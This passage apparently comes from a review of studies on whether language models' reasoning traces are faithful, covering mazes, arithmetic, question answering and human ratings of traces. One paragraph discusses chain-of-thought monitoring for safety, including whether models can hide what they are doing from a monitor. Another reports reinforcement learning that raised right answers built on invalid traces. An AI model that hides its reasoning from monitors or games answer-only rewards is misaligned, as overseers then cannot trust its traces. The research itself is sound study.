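| Simple simulatability | The explanation points to a different answer | It merely restates the answer |
| LAS | Non-leaking explanations mislead the observer | All explanations leak, so there is no score |
| REV | The explanation adds nothing to a plain restatement | It gives away a yes-or-no answer |
| RORA | The explanation helps only by giving away the answer | Its supporting facts are false |
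| Predicting related answers | The stated reasons don't match the model's behaviour | The model wrote an accurate account afterwards and never used it |
| Causal importance | The trace is idle | The trace matters but makes no sense to a reader |
| Sufficiency | The trace is too vague to lead to an answer | The trace is clear but idle, or clear but wrong |
| Share of undisclosed dependence | The model relies on earlier steps that don't justify the next one | The steps are false but the model uses them as written |
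| Corrupting a finished trace, with the answer line controlled | The model ignores the steps when it reads them | The model ignored them when it wrote them |
| Changing the explanation for a second model | The checker accepts a bad explanation or rejects a right answer because of one | The first model never used its explanation |

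## Training on traces that belong to other problems

A swapped trace belongs to another problem, so a model that does well after training on such traces must get its answers some way other than by following the reasoning in them. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes, because a program can check every step of a maze search as well as the final route.

### Mazes and a written search

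Each maze is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, some free and some walls, with a start and a goal. The model reads a description of the maze and writes a plan, which is a sequence of moves up, down, left or right. A plan is correct if every move leads to a free cell and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter plan exists.

The traces record the work of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an "open list" of cells it has found but not yet explored. It scores each cell by adding two numbers: the moves taken to get there from the start, and an estimate of the moves still needed, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It explores the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. It writes a "create" line for each cell it adds to the list and a "close" line for each cell it explores.

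The table shows the trace for an invented maze with three columns and two rows. The start is (1, 0), the goal is (2, 1), and there is a wall at (2, 0). In each line, the first two numbers are the cell's coordinates, and the numbers after the two c's are the moves so far and the estimate.

| Trace | What A* does |
|---|---|
| close 1 0 c0 c2 | Explores the start, at least 2 moves from the goal |
| create 0 0 c1 c3; create 1 1 c1 c1 | Adds two free neighbours, with totals of 4 and 2 |
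| close 1 1 c1 c1 | Explores the neighbour with the lower total |
| create 0 1 c2 c2; create 2 1 c2 c0 | Adds two more cells, with totals of 4 and 2 |
| close 2 1 c2 c0 | Reaches the goal, so the plan is up, then right |

The checker replays these lines and keeps its own open list. It rejects a trace if any line is malformed, enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just explored, explores a cell that isn't on the open list, or explores the same cell twice. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different plan from the one the model gives. It doesn't test whether the search was optimal, so a model can explore cells in a poor order and still pass.

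The researchers made swapped traces by shuffling the traces among the mazes while keeping each maze's correct plan. If the trace in the table were paired with a maze that starts at (7, 12), the checker would reject the trace's first line.

The researchers used the design of a small Qwen model, with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random parameters so that earlier training could not affect the results. Each training set had 500,000 mazes. They generated one set with Wilson's algorithm, which produces branching corridors with no loops. For the other, they placed walls at random over 30% to 50% of the grid, following an earlier maze-solving project called Searchformer.

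### Right plans after irrelevant traces

On new Wilson mazes, a model trained on plans alone solved 10.0%. A model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of its correct plans came with valid traces. A model trained on traces swapped in from other problems solved 83.3%, though none of its traces were valid.

The 3.4-point difference between the last two models is about as large as chance could produce with 1,000 test mazes, and each figure comes from one training run, so the safest reading treats the two models as equal. The 73-point gap between swapped traces and no traces is far too large to be due to chance.

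The researchers also tested the models on types of maze absent from the training data. Kruskal mazes resemble Wilson's, depth-first mazes have long corridors, and "drunkard's walk" mazes look like caves with open chambers and loops. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
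| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

In the Searchformer family, swapped traces beat correct ones on every type of maze, with 95.4% against 62.1% on the drunkard's walk. The advantage remained when the researchers retrained both models from different random parameters (87.8% against 66.3%) and when they shuffled the traces differently (92.5%). But they trained no plans-only model on Searchformer mazes, so the results don't show whether swapped traces were better than no traces.

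Faults in the traces suggest why correct traces did worse. Across all five test sets, 31% of the traces from the Searchformer model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4% from the model trained on swapped ones. A model trained on swapped traces can output a search through some other maze, regardless of the one it is given, and then work out the plan from the question. A model trained on correct traces has to follow the actual maze, so a mistake in the trace can also lead to a wrong plan.

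A test in *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion study with the same set-up, fits this account. Valmeekam and colleagues gave a model trained on correct Wilson traces 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves almost immediately. The model solved only 5 and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. On ordinary Wilson mazes, it did write longer traces for harder problems, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between its trace length and A*'s. On Searchformer mazes, the correlation was 0.02.

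### Longer problems

Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes reach a right plan after an invalid trace. In the Searchformer family, 18.9% of the model's right plans for the type of maze it was trained on followed invalid traces. This happens more often on problems harder than those in training. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on easier and harder mazes.

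| Length of A*'s trace (tokens) | Right plans | Valid traces behind right plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The researchers conclude that the model picked up the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. Some of the decline is due to length, because a longer trace has more chances to contain a fault. If the test traces in the training range average 2,250 tokens, 87.9% of them are valid, and the chance of a fault per token stays the same, then about 0.879^(4,250/2,250), or 78%, of traces with 4,250 tokens should be valid. The actual figure was 51.8%, so length alone explains less than a third of the drop, and the model also became more likely to make a fault per token.

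The same arithmetic makes the results on familiar mazes look more impressive. At five tokens a line, a trace of 2,000 tokens has 400 lines. For 97.7% of such traces to be valid, the model can make only about 6 faults per 100,000 lines.

### Mixing correct and swapped traces

In training sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the correct traces for irrelevant ones, then rose again when they swapped all of them. The model solved 64.7% of Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half, and 60.0% with three quarters. The fully swapped model matched or beat the one trained on correct traces. If irrelevant traces were simply a weaker form of teaching, accuracy should have fallen steadily as their share grew.

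Valmeekam and colleagues take this as evidence that consistency matters more than correctness. The two routes to an answer described earlier suggest a related explanation. A model trained only on correct traces can learn to read the plan off the trace, and one trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore the trace and use the maze. A mixed set provides fewer examples for learning each method, and the model must also identify which kind of trace it has just written.

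In the half-swapped model, 81.2% of the traces that accompanied correct plans were valid, even though only half of the training traces belonged to their mazes. This resembles the earlier examples of scattered errors. Among mazes with a given start, half of the training traces have the right first cell, while the swapped traces begin all over the grid, so the right cell can still be the most probable one. When three quarters of the traces were swapped, the share of valid traces accompanying correct plans fell to 30.3%.

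*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) also found that the most sensible trace isn't always the best training material. Its models learned to find shortest paths through graphs by training on traces of varying efficiency. With the same number of training tokens, the model trained on the longest traces, which backtracked systematically, was more accurate than those trained on efficient or intermediate ones. This supports the idea that regular structure helps, but it can't show that relevance is unimportant, because the experiment didn't vary whether the traces belonged to the problem.

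### Rewarding right plans

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further on 10,000 new mazes using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with 16 attempts at each maze. The table gives results on the type of maze each model was trained on. The half-swapped and three-quarter-swapped models were trained on the smaller Wilson sets.

| Model | Right plans before | Right plans after | Valid traces behind right plans, before | After |
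|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| Wilson, three quarters swapped | 60.0% | 91.2% | 30.3% | 13.2% |
| Wilson, all swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer, all swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Every model got better at mazes, and the two fully swapped models became nearly perfect, though their traces remained useless to a reader. Training that rewards only the plan does not push a model to start writing relevant traces if irrelevant ones already lead to correct plans.

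The Searchformer model trained on correct traces is the most worrying case. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of mazes for which it produced a right plan with a valid trace, about 46% before reinforcement learning and 39% afterward. Right plans with invalid traces rose from about 11% of mazes to 50%, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. Across all the test sets, malformed traces fell from 31% to 22%, but traces whose first fault was exploring a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The model may have learned to finish its traces in a way that made them valid less often.

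Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The Wilson model trained on correct traces gained almost ten points of accuracy while the validity of its traces stayed near 98%. The study doesn't explain why the two families differ. A later section covers what happens to explanations in other experiments that reward only the answer.

### Does the meaning of a trace matter?

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that if accuracy is the goal, enforcing the meaning of traces is unnecessary and possibly misleading. Their experiment shows that a model can reach high accuracy without traces that fit the problem, but not that a model trained on correct traces makes no use of their meaning. The two models could solve the same mazes in different ways. The study compares training sets without altering the traces a trained model has written, so it doesn't show whether the plans depended on those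 traces.

A swapped trace still carries some information, because it is a legal search through another maze. A model can learn from it which cells are neighbours and how coordinates work, and the researchers acknowledge that it keeps "some generic domain information". The trace also gives the model thousands of extra tokens before it produces a plan, and the dot experiments showed that extra tokens can help even when they are blank. Training a model with dots of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include this test.

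The check on a pretrained model gave the opposite result from the main experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters as the main experiment's model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces in English. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
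| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the main ones and stress how much swapped traces improved on the untrained model. But training on plans alone improved on it slightly more on Wilson mazes and much more on the drunkard's walk, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct plan there came with a valid trace. In this model, the content of the traces did matter on unfamiliar mazes with long corridors.

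The researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format. That would explain its high plans-only score on Wilson mazes, but it would also make the experiment a poor test of whether a pretrained model can learn anything from swapped traces. The score also shows that a large enough model can solve these mazes without a trace, so the small plans-only model's 10.0% isn't a limit set by the task.

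### A follow-up with arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested swapped traces on arithmetic and got a different result. It used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems that state how quantities depend on one another. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 gives 16. A program can check the whole trace against the quantities each step should use.

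The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. One model learned from swapped traces, and another from answers alone. For a third kind of model, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each correct trace and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of right answers, and the last column is for models trained on traces with the first 30% of sentences shuffled. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

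| Operations | Correct traces | Answer only | Swapped traces | First 30% scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 72.9 | 56.7 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 29.7 | 95.1 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 | 74.9 |
| 20 (harder than training) | 83.3 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 43.5 |

On a mix of problems within the training range, the model trained on swapped traces scored 81.7% and the answer-only model scored 87.6%. The swapped traces therefore did slight harm, even though 81.7% seems close to the maze result. These averages don't show how the effect varied with difficulty. Swapped traces did no harm on problems the model could solve directly, but on long ones its accuracy was close to the always-zero score. The earlier analysis of the loss predicts this pattern, since an irrelevant trace can't break a calculation into manageable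 steps.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks need different amounts of serial computation, meaning steps that depend on the result of an earlier one. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same grid size, while longer iGSM problems add more dependent steps. This explains why swapped traces fail on long arithmetic problems, but it doesn't fully explain why they helped so much in mazes. Extra computation is a plausible reason, as with the dots, though neither study tests this directly. The maze traces are very long, and a model may be able to work on several parts of a maze at once.

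The scrambled traces show that an invalid trace can still contain useful information. None of the traces from those models passed the checker, but at 15 operations the model in the last column scored 74.9%, three times the answer-only model's score. The end of its trace was still readable, so the model could use it for part of the calculation. With only the first 10% scrambled, the model was as accurate as one trained on correct traces. A validity score of 0% can therefore describe a trace with nothing relevant in it or one that contains most of a solution.

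The same is true of the mistakes made by models trained on correct traces. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of the model's 2,376 right answers, or 31.6%, had an invalid trace, up from 0.5% at 15 operations. In 352 of the 750, the checker couldn't parse the trace. In 377, a step used the wrong quantity, and in 234 of these the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value. In another 119, the model used a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero, which erased the error, so the answer was right by luck.

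### Whether to call traces reasoning

In *Position*, the maze researchers (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) use their results to argue that the field should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They argue that these names have little evidence behind them, give users false confidence and lead researchers to study the wrong things, such as whether longer traces show harder thinking. They prefer the neutral term "derivational trace".

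*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. The paper accepts that traces improve accuracy and that some may make sense to a reader, but argues that their readability may be accidental, because models learn from text in which people explain themselves. It proposes that a trace works as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. Such an addition needn't be readable, and the paper points out that DeepSeek lost some accuracy when it trained a model to stop mixing English and Chinese in its traces. It recommends checking the answer itself to decide whether to trust it.

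Two of the position paper's arguments are weaker. It claims that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but the figures it relies on, from the trust experiment by Palod and colleagues, barely support this. It also dismisses the "aha" in DeepSeek R1's traces, arguing that a model has no internal state that could suddenly change and that the text before and after "aha" differs by only one token. But the dot experiments showed that a model's internal values matter as well as its text. Researchers would have to measure whether an "aha" coincides with a real change in those values.

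Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) sets out the disagreement in interviews. Kambhampati compares traces to words people mumble to jog their memory, when the choice of words hardly matters. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses critical papers from the previous summer and describes his company's model as "reasoning like a human would". He points to its proof of a famous open problem in geometry and to the reasoning OpenAI released with it, although Quanta notes that this was a rewritten summary, not the raw trace. A correct proof is excellent evidence of what a model can do but much weaker evidence of how it did it, since the maze models were nearly perfect even though their traces were useless. But those models are tiny and learned from deliberately shuffled data, so they can't show that a leading model's traces are empty.

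Safety researchers defend traces for a different reason. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) want developers to keep traces readable so that people and programs can monitor them for signs of bad behaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on that paper, Korbak calls such monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity and says developers were lucky that models ended up reasoning in ordinary language. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that traces are often unfaithful. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and Valmeekam and colleagues think relying on traces for monitoring is unwise in safety-critical settings.

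The maze results are stronger evidence against treating a trace as a proof than against monitoring it. One wrong step invalidates a proof, but a monitor can tolerate many errors if the trace still reveals a harmful plan. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring imperfect traces can be useful, and they cite work showing that models struggle to hide what they are doing on tasks they can't complete without writing out steps. Their own results partly support this, since models with irrelevant traces failed on exactly the problems that needed many steps. But they also warn that a trace can be necessary and still be wrong, so a monitor might read the text the model depended on and see an incorrect derivation.

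## Wrong traces with right answers in question answering

The swapped traces in the maze study were mostly valid searches through the wrong maze. A trace can also be about the right problem but contain faulty reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on such traces, each followed by the right answer. They released the study in May 2025 and presented it at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Each question comes with text containing the information needed to answer it, so the model doesn't have to remember any facts.

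### Two steps that a program can check

The main dataset, CoTemp QA, contains questions about which facts about people were true at the same time. In *Living in the Moment*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) built it from dated facts in the public database Wikidata and sorted the questions into four types. In "equal" questions, two facts cover the same dates. In "overlap" questions, they share part of their dates, and in "during" questions, one fact's dates fall entirely within the other's. "Mix" questions combine these relations and usually have more than one answer.

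Bhambri and colleagues used a program to write a two-step trace for each question. The first step names the question's type, and the second lists the facts needed to answer it. The dataset supplies both, so a program can check each step of a model's trace separately from its answer.

In one question, the model has to say who else employed Stine Bosse while she worked for the company TDC, from September 2004 to February 2006. Two of the other employers in the passage, Tryg and Alka, employed her from September 2002 to February 2011, so her time at TDC falls within both jobs.

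| | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Question type | During | Mix |
| Facts to use | Tryg, 2002–2011; Alka, 2002–2011 | Thomas Edison State University, 2007–2011 |
| Answer in the training example | Tryg and Alka | Tryg and Alka |

The wrong trace gives the wrong type and cites a job that began more than a year after she left TDC. The other wrong traces are built the same way, and some are absurd. For a question about a nineteenth-century Canadian politician, the wrong trace cites his time as Prime Minister of Albania, apparently a false fact added to the passage as a distraction.

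The researchers split two other datasets in the same way. In MARCO, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, the type is the kind of answer the question asks for, such as a person, place or number. bAbI, a set of simple artificial puzzles, has 11 types, including counting and basic deduction. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct traces, one on wrong traces and one on answers alone.

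### Accuracy with correct and wrong traces

On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B answered 60.33% of questions correctly after training on answers alone. It scored 52.88% after training with correct traces and 63.88% after training with wrong ones. The other results are in the table.

| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
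| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, 8B model | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues emphasise that training on wrong traces can produce more correct answers than training on correct ones, and suggest that models learn a trace's structure while ignoring its meaning. The first row is their best evidence. CoTemp QA has 950 test questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between wrong and correct traces. But chance could easily explain the gap of less than four points between training on wrong traces and training on answers alone.

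The results were different on the other datasets. On MARCO, both models scored about five or six points lower with wrong traces than with correct ones. On bAbI, the Llama model scored eight points lower with wrong traces, a difference of 31 of the 376 test questions, while Qwen's apparent gain comes from only three questions. The 8B model also did slightly worse with wrong traces. The content of the traces therefore affected accuracy in several cases, though not always in the same direction.

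Training on answers alone worked about as well as training on correct traces, or better, in every row except one. The exception is Qwen on MARCO, where the answer-only score of 3.4% is suspiciously low. The smaller Llama model scored 33.4% after the same kind of training, so Qwen may have failed to learn the expected answer format. Elsewhere, the models could apparently go straight from the passage to the answer. A task that doesn't need a trace is a poor test of whether traces have to be correct, because a model can ignore a wrong one with little loss of accuracy.

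### Why correct traces may have lowered accuracy

The correct traces leave out the hard part of the task. Finding Bosse's other employers requires comparing the dates of each job with her dates at TDC. The trace uses the word "during" and lists Tryg and Alka, but it doesn't include the comparison. The model must make that comparison before it writes the second step, just as it would before writing an answer.

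Su and colleagues found that comparing time periods helped much more than ordinary reasoning. They tested GPT-4, then a leading model, without fine-tuning. It scored 54.7 overall when it answered directly and 54.1 when told to think step by step. With a few solved examples it scored 64.2, and adding ordinary reasoning to those examples raised the score only to 65.0. With examples that instead listed the dates and showed which periods overlapped, it scored 75.8.

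One of their questions asks where Alexander Oppenheim worked while Klaus Fuchs was at a British research centre from 1946 to 1950. GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step answer considered only a job Oppenheim began in 1968 and concluded that there was no information. With the date comparisons, it found both universities that had employed him from 1949. A CoTemp trace can therefore be useful, but the correct traces in the fine-tuning study weren't.

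Correct traces might even do harm. As with the mazes, a model trained on correct traces may carry mistakes from its trace into its answer, while a model trained on wrong traces learns to go back to the question. This can't be the full explanation here, because even when Qwen's trace was entirely correct and it only had to copy the answer, its answer was wrong 42.76% of the time.

The wrong traces also contain some information about the answer. Suppose a passage has ten facts, only one of them relevant, and the wrong trace cites one of the other nine at random. A model that gives each of the ten facts a probability of 0.10 adds 2.30 to the loss. If it can identify the relevant fact and rule it out, it can divide its probability among the other nine and reduce this to 2.20. Training on irrelevant facts therefore slightly rewards learning which fact is relevant. This is another difference from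 swapped traces, which are independent of the answer, although nobody has shown that such learning happened in the study.

### How well the models learned each step

Training on wrong traces made the models worse at the first step, identifying the question type. On CoTemp QA, Qwen identified the type correctly 47.06% of the time after training on correct traces and 20.36% after training on wrong ones. For the Llama model, the figures were 39.09% and 18.8%.

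Even the higher figures are poor. Of the 950 test questions, 619 are of the "during" type, so a model that always wrote "during" would be right 65% of the time. If the researchers averaged the four types equally, that model would score 25%, in which case the trained models did learn something. Either way, models trained on correct traces often got the first step wrong. The comparison is between models that mostly got the type wrong and models that got it wrong even more often, so we can't tell from it what a model with reliably correct traces would do.

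The fact-finding scores are harder to understand. The table gives the results for the Llama model.

| | Right type, correct traces | Right type, wrong traces | Right facts, correct traces | Right facts, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | 39.1% | 18.8% | 79.4% | 73.6% |
| MARCO | 59.9% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 43.9% |
| bAbI | 61.7% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

Models trained to cite irrelevant facts rarely cited relevant ones on bAbI, but on CoTemp QA the Llama model still scored about 74% for citing relevant facts and Qwen about 57%. Guessing can't explain these scores, because the original dataset has on average about 14 facts per subject and 1.4 answers per question, so a fact picked at random would be relevant about 10% of the time. On MARCO, training on irrelevant facts seems to have doubled the Llama model's ability to find relevant ones, and Qwen's score rose from 40.6% to 52.5%.

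One possible explanation is that the scoring gives credit for partial matches. In a question about the bishop Thomas Wenski, the relevant fact is that he became titular bishop on June 24, 1997, and the wrong trace says that he became auxiliary bishop on the same day. The two sentences differ by a single word, so a measure of shared words would rate the wrong fact highly. Some of the supposedly irrelevant facts may also have been relevant, or the program may have compared the output with the facts from the wrong-trace training set. Until someone settles this, the scores of 57% and 74% can't show that the models found the right facts or that the traces were as wrong as intended.

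The bAbI results may also contain an error. After training on correct traces, Qwen and Llama are reported to have scores identical to the last decimal for answers, question types and facts. This could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely.

### What the 28% means

According to the study's abstract, correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. This figure cannot be the share of fully correct traces that led to right answers, because after training on correct traces that share was not close to 28% on any of the three datasets. It was 48% for Llama and 57% for Qwen on CoTemp QA, 5% and 7% on MARCO, and 94% and 96% on bAbI.

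The number does appear if we calculate how often Qwen got both the trace and the answer right on CoTemp QA:

1. Qwen's answers were wrong for 47.12% of the questions, and 44.32% of those wrong answers followed a correct trace. That makes 20.9% of all questions.
2. These cases were 42.76% of all the correct traces, so Qwen wrote a correct trace for about 48.8% of questions.
3. Subtracting the 20.9% with wrong answers leaves 28.0% with both a correct trace and a right answer.

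A low figure of this kind is weak evidence about whether a correct trace helps. If half of the traces and half of the answers were right and the two were unrelated, both would be right 25% of the time. Even if every correct trace led to a right answer, the figure couldn't exceed the share of correct traces, about 49%.

The same calculation implies that Qwen answered correctly after about 49% of its faulty traces and 57% of its correct ones. These figures are approximate, because a trace can't be fully correct unless its question type is right, which was true only 47.06% of the time. Adjusting for this shrinks the gap from about eight points to about five, so right answers seem to have been slightly more common after correct traces.

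### The test of independence

To find out whether trace correctness and answer correctness were related, the researchers used a chi-squared test. It sorts the cases into the four combinations of right and wrong, and compares the observed number in each, *O*, with the number expected if the two were unrelated, *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

A larger value means the counts fit independence less well. With four combinations, the usual threshold is 3.841, which unrelated data would exceed 5% of the time. The study reports values of 0.34 and 2.93. On their project page, Bhambri and colleagues present these results as confirmation that traces and answers are independent.

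But a value below the threshold shows only that the test didn't find convincing evidence of a relationship. Unrelated data would give 2.93 or more only about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a relationship. The test can also miss a real one. If half of 950 traces were correct, and right answers followed 53% of the correct traces and 47% of the faulty ones, a test with this threshold would miss the difference slightly more than half the time. To support near-independence, the researchers would need to give the range of differences that fits their data and show that even the largest is too small to matter.

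The way they grade traces also makes a relationship between traces and answers harder to find. A trace counts as correct only if both steps are right, but the question type hardly matters to someone looking for the answer. A trace that labels the Bosse question "overlap" but cites Tryg and Alka still gives a reader everything needed to answer it. Such cases seem to have been common. The Llama model found the right facts for 79.4% of CoTemp questions and the right type for 39.1%, so at least 40% of its traces had the right facts and the wrong type, assuming the fact-finding score is accurate. A better test would compare the answers with the facts alone.

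On bAbI, the Llama model trained on correct traces gave right answers with faulty traces in 71.54% of cases. It answered almost every question correctly, so there was little variation with which to test whether wrong answers were more common after faulty traces.

### The traces people found clear

The researchers also asked which traces people find easiest to understand. They collected DeepSeek R1's traces for CoTemp training questions and kept those with right answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote a summary of each trace in under 100 words and a separate explanation of the answer. Together with the R1 traces and the program-written correct traces, this gave four kinds of text.

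The team recruited 100 people online and split them into four groups of 25. Each group saw the same five questions and answers with one kind of text, and rated that text on a five-point scale. The detailed ratings are in Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-written traces |
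|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of 25 or 125 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are probably averages. The differences between the R1 traces and the program-written ones are large and, based on the statistical tests, unlikely to be due to chance.

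Training gave nearly the opposite order. The researchers fine-tuned four models on each kind of text, and R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in all but Qwen3-8B. The program-written traces, both correct and wrong, produced the lowest accuracy.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the most useful training traces need not make sense to people. R1's traces are weak evidence for this, because they contain the comparisons that the program-written traces leave out. For the Bosse question, R1's trace goes through her employers one by one, rules out those with the wrong dates, and finds that Tryg and Alka cover her whole time at TDC. These steps are tedious to read but relevant to the answer. R1's traces are also much longer, which gives the model more computation, and the researchers kept only those with right answers. The experiment can't separate these advantages, but it does show that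 choosing training traces for their clarity may produce a less accurate model.

The researchers recommend training on whatever gives the best accuracy and writing separate explanations for users. That would spare users the long traces, but a separate explanation can introduce errors. One of the five questions in the study asks which positions the Canadian politician Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he sat in the House of Commons. R1 correctly answered Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The explanation written afterward contradicts half of that answer, accepting only the first position on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers. The explanations as a group still scored 4.29 for consistency with the facts.

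### What clarity ratings leave unmeasured

None of the four groups rated the wrong traces, so the study can't show whether clarity helps people notice errors. A wrong trace is two short sentences, like a correct one, and is probably just as easy to follow. A reader would have to check the dates to spot the mistake in the Bosse example. A better experiment would mix correct and wrong traces and ask people to tell them apart.

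The ratings also don't measure whether readers understood how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a small part of this with 80 people and traces for school word problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and counted the deleted sentence as a cause if the later sentence's meaning changed. Participants then had to pick the cause from four earlier sentences. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on a choice, it was right only about 40% of the time.

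In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. A remark about breaking the problem down step by step influenced that step. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, probably because the distance was also in the question. The test therefore partly measures what makes a model move from one topic to the next, which readers may not think of as reasoning. The changes also needn't have affected the final answer. The test still shows that people can find a trace easy to read and have little idea which parts influenced the rest.

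*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines which reasoning steps influence the answer itself. The text alone gave a reasonable indication of which steps had been important when the answer was wrong, but almost none when it was right, which is the case that matters most here.

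## Errors in mathematical traces and when they lower accuracy

In the question-answering experiments, the passage contained the facts needed for the answer, so a model could ignore a bad trace and lose little accuracy. A small model is less able to ignore a bad trace on a word problem, because it usually needs several calculations to reach the answer. Misra and colleagues measured the effect of wrong calculations in the training data using OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

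### One error carried through a solution

The researchers wanted to insert mistakes that models really make. They collected 601 solutions with wrong answers from a lightly trained version of the model, read thirty of them to define six types of error, and then sorted the whole set. They found at least one of the six types in 93.51% of the solutions. They then wrote a program to insert these errors into correct GSM8K solutions.

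In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. The question is how many students are in the class. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12 brown-eyed students, then multiplies 12 by 3/2 to get 18.

| Error | What the program changed | Damaged working |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The result of an equation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722; 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
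| Hallucination | A number, to a random one | 8 × 2 = 16; 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
| Operator | Division to multiplication | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
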